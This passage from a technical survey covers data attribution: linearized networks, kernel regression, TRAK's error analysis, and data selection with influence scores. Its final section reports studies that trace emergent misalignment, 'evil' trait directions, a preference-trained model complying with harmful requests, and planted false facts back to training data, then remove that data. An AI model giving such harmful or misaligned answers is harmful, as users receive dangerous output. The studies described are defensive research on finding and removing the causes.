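The first term is the linear prediction, and the second is the whole error. Each parameter moves by an amount of order 1/√n, but the effects of all 2n parameters add up, so the change in the output doesn't shrink as n grows. The error shrinks as 1/n. The kernel also changes only by order 1/n.

The scaling of the output matters as much as the width. If the output is divided by n instead of √n, the learning rate has to be n times larger for the output to change at the same speed. Each parameter then moves by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the network never becomes linear.

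Lee and colleagues study fully connected networks trained on squared error. They prove that if the learning rate is below a threshold, the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearization stays of order 1/√n throughout training, where n is the network's width. The result holds for a fixed dataset as the width grows, and in their experiments the gap was larger for larger datasets. They also found close agreement for a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with squared error. With cross-entropy, the agreement could become much worse late in training, when some outputs keep growing.

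Ordinary training often doesn't meet these conditions. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the curvature would stay constant, so the rise in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues observed is a sign that the kernel was changing.

### Later in training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how the kernel changes in ordinary image classifiers, mainly a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then kept changing at a constant rate. They also trained the network normally for part of the run, linearized it, and finished training the linear version. When they switched after 15% to 45% of the usual training time, the linear version performed as well as a network trained normally throughout.

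Two networks can be equally accurate and still respond differently when the same training examples are removed. The measure of kernel change also ignores the kernel's overall scale, although a network whose kernel is twice as large learns twice as fast from the same error.

The early phase also helped determine where training ended. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different minibatches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended in the same region of low loss, while copies made earlier could end in different regions. If removing data can have a similar effect to changing the minibatches, removing it early could lead the network to a different region, which a derivative would not predict.

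### Fine-tuning language models

A pretrained model may need only small changes to learn a new task, so fine-tuning could be nearly linear. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) with RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For example, the model judged a review by choosing "great" or "terrible" to complete a sentence added after it. Each training set had 16 or 64 examples per class.

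Regression with the pretrained model's kernel consistently did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 tasks. These are some of the results for 64 examples per class, in percent correct:

| Task | Fine-tuning with SGD | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

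Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned network was close to linear and whether its kernel had stayed the same, because a kernel can solve a task even if fine-tuning doesn't follow it. Eight tasks passed both tests, but the thresholds were lenient. The linearized network had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and a kernel whose values all doubled would still have counted as unchanged.

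The prompt mattered a great deal. For TREC it was only a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. Replacing the prompt with a new classification layer made the kernel fall behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap had been 3. The learning rate also mattered. On a news task that the kernel could solve, fine-tuning with Adam was not close to linear, probably because the best-performing learning rate was too high.

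Adam needs a different kernel, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(z)), because its early steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradient's entries. This kernel describes only the beginning of training. Malladi and colleagues cite work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large.

They also prove that if full fine-tuning with SGD behaves like a kernel method, LoRA with a high enough rank does too, with nearly the same kernel. LoRA adds a product BA of two small matrices to each frozen weight matrix. One factor starts at random values and the other at zero, so the initial gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, and this projection roughly preserves dot products. But the product is not linear in its factors. If A starts at zero and both factors change, the weights change by BδA + δBδA, and the linearization leaves out the second term.

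A more recent test gives less support for linear fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base using LoRA with rank 8, and added a penalty of strength λ that pulls the parameters towards their pretrained values. They then compared the result with a linearized model. For SST-2:

| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the parameters | Difference between outputs | KL divergence between predictions | Accuracy |
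|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

The gap between the two models is smaller with no penalty than with λ = 0.1 or 1, although the paper concludes that a stronger penalty brings them closer. The gaps are also large. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the table gives averages per example in natural-log units, a value of 0.54 is roughly the gap between a model that gives an answer 90% probability and one that gives it 40%. The paper's theorem also doesn't guarantee close agreement over a long run, because its upper bound on the gap keeps growing with training time.

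*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes the linear approximation as empirically supported for pretrained language models, but the measurements above come from a model that is tiny by current standards. MAGIC's accurate predictions for a larger fine-tuned model do not show that its training was nearly linear. They require only that a run with slightly different data stay close to the recorded run, which can itself be far from linear.

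When fine-tuning is nearly linear, kernel regression can replace retraining without assuming that the effects of examples add up. *Helpful or Harmful Data* (2024) uses it to compute Shapley values, solving a regression problem for each subset of the data instead of fine-tuning a model.

### How TRAK uses the linearization

TRAK linearizes the network at the end of training instead of the start. For a classifier, Park and colleagues choose the output f = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so if f is linear in the parameters, training is a logistic regression with the gradients ∇f as its features. The loss itself remains curved. The method has five steps:

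1. Compute the gradient of f for every training example at the final parameters.
2. Randomly project each gradient onto k numbers. Call the result φᵢ for training example i and φ for the target, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the φᵢ.
3. Score example i as φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of its correct class.
4. Repeat this for several models trained on different random subsets of the data, and combine their averages.
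5. Set small scores to zero and move the others towards zero.

The formula in step 3 is a simplified influence function. It leaves out the leverage correction and the curvature weights of the logistic loss, but Park and colleagues found that this made little difference. Averaging over models reduces seed noise. Training them on subsets helps with duplicates, since some subsets contain only one of the copies, though the final scores are still additive.

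TRAK can find influential examples that are not obvious from their content. When it was used to trace a language model's facts to its training text, removing the passages with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with only 12% when the passages that state the facts were removed.

### How large TRAK's errors are

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse the linearization, the one-step formula (with the leverage correction included) and the random projection. Their theorems apply under these conditions:

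- The model has fewer parameters than training examples, and both numbers are large.
- The training data come from a model of the same form as the fitted one, with true parameters β*.
- Training reaches the minimum, near which the loss is well behaved and curves upwards in every direction.
- The test example is either identical to the training example in question or independent of the whole training set.

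The true influence here is the leave-one-out effect on the test output. For n training examples, and ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Identical test example | Independent test example |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β*‖²/n | at most ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from linearizing the network | at most ‖β*‖²/n | at most ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from the one-step formula | at most ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | at most ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |

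The linearization error can therefore be as large as the influence itself, and Tong and colleagues argue in an appendix that it is this large for identical examples. But an example's influence on an identical test example is larger than on an independent one by a factor of about ‖β*‖, which they expect to be large. The linearized scores preserve this separation, so they can identify the examples with large influence even if they get the order and sizes of the influences wrong.

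Part of this error is a miscalculated derivative, not linearization error as defined earlier. Linearizing the outputs replaces the full Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which changes the estimated derivative even for a tiny change in a data weight. A larger dataset may not reduce the relative error if the number of parameters grows with it.

In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, typical linearized influences were 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as the true ones. The researchers measured the separation between identical and independent examples by dividing the 5th percentile of influences on identical examples by the 95th percentile of influences on independent ones. This ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 for the linearized ones.

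The random projection did more harm, reducing the ratio to 1.11 when k was half the number of parameters d, and to 0.42 when k was a tenth of d. In theory, projection shrinks the scores for identical examples by a factor of k/d, but those for independent examples only by √(k/d). If ‖β*‖ is 20, the separation between the two sets of scores disappears when k is about 1/400 of d.

TRAK often reduces millions of parameters to a few thousand numbers. But networks with millions of parameters usually have more parameters than training examples, so the theorems do not apply to them. Tong and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour on CIFAR-10. They also extend the analysis to test examples that are merely correlated with a training example. For these, the influence and the errors shrink in proportion to the correlation.

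### When the data change the kernel

Feature learning means that the kernel changes in response to the training data. Removing an example therefore changes both what the network learns with its existing features and the features themselves. Kernel regression and TRAK hold the kernel fixed, so they capture only the first effect.

Consider a network with two parameters, u and v, which start at 0.1 and 0. Its output is u on example A and u·v on example B, and both labels are 1. The network first takes one step on A with a learning rate of 1, which raises u to 1. It then takes 20 steps on B with a learning rate of 0.1, after which its output on B is 0.97. Without the step on A, u is 0.1 when training on B begins, so the network learns much more slowly and its output on B reaches only 0.10.

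| Method | Predicted fall in the output on B without A |
|---|---|
| Kernel at the initial parameters | 0 |
| TRAK's formula at the final parameters, without projection | 0 |
| Exact derivative through the run | 0.10 |
| True effect | 0.87 |

At the start of training, the gradients of the two outputs are perpendicular, so the initial kernel predicts no effect. At the end, the linearized network has enough parameters to fit B with or without A, so TRAK's formula also gives zero. The exact derivative includes the change in the kernel and gets the sign right, but it describes only small changes in A's weight, when u is close to 1.

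Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that learned features matter for attribution. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from networks trained for different numbers of epochs, and the LDS rose from 0.100 after one epoch to 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. The networks' predicted probabilities also changed, so the change in the kernel may not explain the whole improvement. A kernel from late in training describes the finished network's features better, but it holds those features fixed, so it can't be used to find which examples produced them.

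## Selecting and filtering data with approximate scores

Developers often use influence scores to choose data, scoring every example in a large pool and then training on the most helpful ones or deleting the most harmful. This is harder to do well with a first-order estimate than predicting the effect of a small removal, because it changes much of the data at once. Keeping 5% of a pool lowers the data weights of the other 95% from 1 to 0, but the derivative is taken with every weight at 1.

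Selection also picks out extreme scores, which are more likely than others to contain large errors. Suppose that each example's score is its true effect plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 5% of examples with the highest scores then have an average score of 2.9 but an average true effect of only 1.5, about half the average score. Selecting the same number of examples with perfect scores would give an average effect of 2.1, and selecting them at random would give an average of about 0.

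Independent errors are a mild case. Similar examples tend to have similar scores, so the top scorers may include many similar examples. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that start at 0, and the target is ½(1 − θ₁)² + ½(1 − θ₂)², which starts at 1. Each example of type A adds 0.3 to θ₁, and each example of type B adds 0.25 to θ₂. The first-order scores are 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B.

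| Six examples chosen | Predicted fall in the target | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| Six of type A | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Three of each | 1.65 | 0.96 |
| Six of type B | 1.5 | 0.375 |

The scores are exact derivatives, and they correctly rank A above B as the first example to add. But the set of six top-scoring examples is the worst of the three.

Selection can therefore tolerate large errors in the magnitude of scores, which would make attribution's predictions of the effect of deleting data inaccurate. But selection needs examples that work well together, and neither a perfect ranking of individual examples nor a high LDS on random subsets guarantees that.

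### Looking K steps ahead

One way to limit the error is to choose data during training and estimate each example's effect over only the next few steps. Deng and colleagues tested this with the following rule:

1. At step t, draw a batch of candidate examples at random.
2. For each candidate, use AdamW-influence to estimate how leaving it out of this update would change the parameters K steps after the update.
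3. Take the dot product of this change with the target's gradient at the current parameters. The result is the estimated rise in validation loss without the candidate.
4. Update the model on the candidates with the highest scores.

With K = 0, the rule accounts for only the immediate effect of the update. When K covers the rest of the run, the rule takes too much computation to apply during training. The usual substitute is offline selection, which trains once on all the data, scores the examples over the whole run, and retrains from scratch on the best ones.

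A longer look-ahead can correct mistakes about effects that fade or reverse. In the earlier case of a training example that looks helpful at first but proves harmful, the net effect changes sign after 11 steps, so a rule with K = 10 would keep the example and a rule with K = 25 would reject it. But linearization error also accumulates over those steps, so beyond some point a larger K makes the scores worse.

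Deng and colleagues tested K values of 2, 5, 10 and 25 on a small network that classified handwritten digits. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A larger K is expected to work better at a lower learning rate because errors build up more slowly. The best K at 10⁻⁴ could be higher than 25, the largest value tested.

They also compared selecting data during training with selecting it offline, using two digit classifiers and Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on two instruction datasets. With K between 2 and 10, selection during training matched or beat offline selection in all four settings. It also did better with AdamW-influence than with the SGD formula, so matching the formula to the optimizer improved the selected data as well as the scores.

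Deng and colleagues attribute offline selection's worse performance to the larger error over a full run. But offline selection also uses scores from an earlier run on different data, while selection during training uses scores for the current model. The tests of different K values are better evidence about the horizon, but they cover only one small network. Deng and colleagues expect that offline selection can be as good or better when the learning rate is low, the run is short, or the selection is for late fine-tuning.

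### Recomputing the derivative after each change

Metagradient descent keeps the full horizon but changes the dataset gradually. Engstrom and colleagues describe a dataset by how many copies of each pool example it contains, and start from a random selection. Each round then has three stages:

1. Train on the current dataset. At one chosen step, add every example in the pool to the loss with a weight of zero, and compute the metagradient with respect to these weights.
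2. Pick a random fraction of the pool. Add one copy of each picked example whose derivative is negative, since more of it should lower the target loss. Remove one copy if the derivative is positive, unless there are none left.
3. Repeat with the new dataset.

The method uses only the sign of each derivative, so errors in magnitude don't affect it. Each round changes only a fraction of the counts, which keeps the change to the dataset small, and the next round recomputes the derivatives on the updated dataset. In the toy model above, the derivative for A falls from 0.3 to 0.03 once the dataset contains three A examples, so the next round would favour B.

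Engstrom and colleagues tested metagradient descent on the small version of DataComp, a competition in which entrants choose data for training a model that matches images with text. The organizers fix the training procedure and average the results on 38 tests. Metagradient descent beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random data, and it surpassed that entry after a few rounds.

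In a second experiment, they chose instruction data for Gemma-2B from a pool of 270,679 examples. Their main comparison was with LESS, which ranks examples once using a single-step formula for Adam.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains are modest for a method that differentiates through training again in every round. Metagradient descent also uses a more exact derivative than LESS and recomputes it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Recomputing the derivative doesn't prevent overfitting, and Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of it, since the method adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target questions.

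In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjust continuous data weights instead of counts. They trained reward models, which predict which of two responses people prefer, on about 155,000 human judgements, targeting science, mathematics and coding questions. Their method reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best method that scored the data once and kept the top examples. Continuous weights allow finer control than keeping or dropping an example, which may explain part of the difference.

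Driss and colleagues found that when TracIn and influence functions kept only a small share of the data, the chosen responses were increasingly long and the test loss rose sharply. They suggest that the reward model learned to use length as a shortcut. They also found that differentiating through only one step or a few steps at a time made their own method significantly worse, so short horizons are not always safer, even though they reduce linearization error.

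*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in robotics. It chooses which demonstrations to collect next using metagradient scores, and recomputes the scores after each new batch because more data from one task may become less useful once the dataset covers that task well.

### Penalizing overlap

Heo and colleagues address redundancy without retraining after each choice. They build the set one example at a time, using a pairwise interaction term that lowers a candidate's score if the candidate resembles examples already in the set. In the toy model, the first A lowers the target by 0.255, less than its score of 0.3 because the target is curved. A second A would then lower it by 0.165 and a first B by 0.219, so the method picks B. After six picks, the set contains three of each, which is the best set in the table.

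They first tested this on small networks with a pool of 5,000 pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. Networks trained on the pictures with the highest first-order scores had a higher test loss than networks trained on random pictures. For small sets of digits, almost all the pictures selected by first-order score came from a few classes. With the overlap penalty, the classes were about as varied as in a random sample, and the test loss was lower than with any other method at every set size.

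The larger experiment selected 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool of instruction data, for each of seven tasks. Heo and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B on random data, computed the scores at that checkpoint, and then fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples. These are some of the results, averaged over five seeds:

| Selection method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) | HellaSwag (common sense) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of all seven |
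|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| First-order influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| Text similarity (NV-Embed) | 58.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| First-order influence with overlap penalty | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

First-order influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, although on two of them the difference was close to the variation between seeds. On GSM8K it got less than half the random set's score. The version with the penalty differs only in the interaction term, so that term accounts for the 9.5-point improvement in the average. With it, the method did better than random selection on every task and had the best score of all methods on five.

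The experiment provides little evidence about the accuracy of the scores, because the penalty could help just by making the set more varied, even if the estimated interactions are wrong. For GSM8K, whose problems are all much alike, choosing similar text worked better than using any influence score.

### Removing the data behind unwanted behaviour

Several recent studies use attribution to find the fine-tuning data that causes a language model to misbehave, then remove that data and retrain the model. Some concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

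In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another language model judge which were misaligned, and used the judged answers as the target for an influence function computed at the final model. For each condition, they removed 20% of the examples and retrained 12 times, with different initializations and data orders.

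| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The changes went in the predicted direction. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, tenths with higher scores generally produced more misalignment across the full ranking. The top tenth produced about 20 points more than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points less. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

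These changes are smaller than an additive estimate would predict. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, so the whole dataset raised the rate by at least 40 points. If the examples' effects added up, removing an average fifth of them would lower the rate by about 8 points, and removing the most influential fifth would lower it by more. The actual changes were roughly zero and 5 points. The examples are highly redundant, and fine-tuning on a random 5% of them made the model as misaligned as the full dataset did.

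The effect of the least influential examples also depends on the rest of the data, so a single score can't describe it. Removing them increased misalignment, as if they had been counteracting it, but training on them alone still produced a misaligned model. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no information about how examples interact.

Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models was generally less effective than using OLMo's own scores. Filtering with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, was also less effective, as removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate.

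In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each an equal mix of harmless and bad examples. Their method scores each example by its estimated influence on how strongly the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% often made the model more "evil" than training on everything. On a dataset of insecure code, models trained on the full mix had an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, and those trained on the selected examples scored about ten times higher.

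They also filtered OASST1, a real collection of conversations with assistants. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples rated safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8 and the same conversational score. The rating that worked best here was a simple measure of how far each example's activations point in the "evil" direction, which is not an influence estimate. The same measure sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, where the gradient-based methods were more reliable.

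*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B. After training on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the two responses matched the change in the model's behaviour. They removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the whole training stage. The rate of harmful answers fell from nearly 8% to 2.9%. It fell to 1.7% when they kept these pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Both changes reduced harmful answers more than the same changes to pairs chosen by LESS or by a language-model judge.

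These results also confirm only a ranking, not the size of an effect. At the start of this kind of training, switching a pair reverses its gradient, so a linear estimate made at that point would predict that switching has twice the effect of removal. Removal cut the rate by 63%, so the predicted cut from switching would be 126%, which is impossible. Switching actually cut the rate by 78%.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test with false facts planted in the training data, such as answers that replace Italy with Canada. After retraining without the ten top-ranked examples for each altered name, models gave fewer false answers when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had. This test, too, measures how well a method finds influential examples, not how accurately it predicts the size of their effect.

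### Checks before use

The most useful check is to retrain on a few filtered datasets, removing as much data as the planned filter would. Accuracy when 1% of the data is removed is weak evidence of accuracy when 20% is removed, and the misalignment results show that the effect of a large removal can be far from the summed effects of small ones. Removing a low-scoring set in one condition and a high-scoring set in another helps, because the two should move the target in opposite directions relative to random removal. Each condition needs several seeds. If the misalignment rate varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of 12 runs has a standard error of 2 points, which is enough to detect a change of 5 points. With three runs each, the standard error is about 4 points.

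These retraining runs should also cover the horizon over which the scores will be used. If the scores come from a window of 100 steps but the model will train for 5,000, a test after 100 steps doesn't show that they are still useful at the end. If the horizon can be chosen, comparing a few horizons on a small run is better than assuming the longest or shortest is best. The comparison should be repeated when the learning rate changes, because the best K in the digit experiment rose fivefold as the rate fell.

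Comparing against a random subset of the same size, trained on for the same number of steps, tests whether the scores help, separately from the effect of having less data. On GSM8K, random selection scored 46.8 and first-order selection scored 19.4. Standard deviations between seeds were less than 3 points, so one run of each would probably have been enough to show that first-order selection did worse than random selection.
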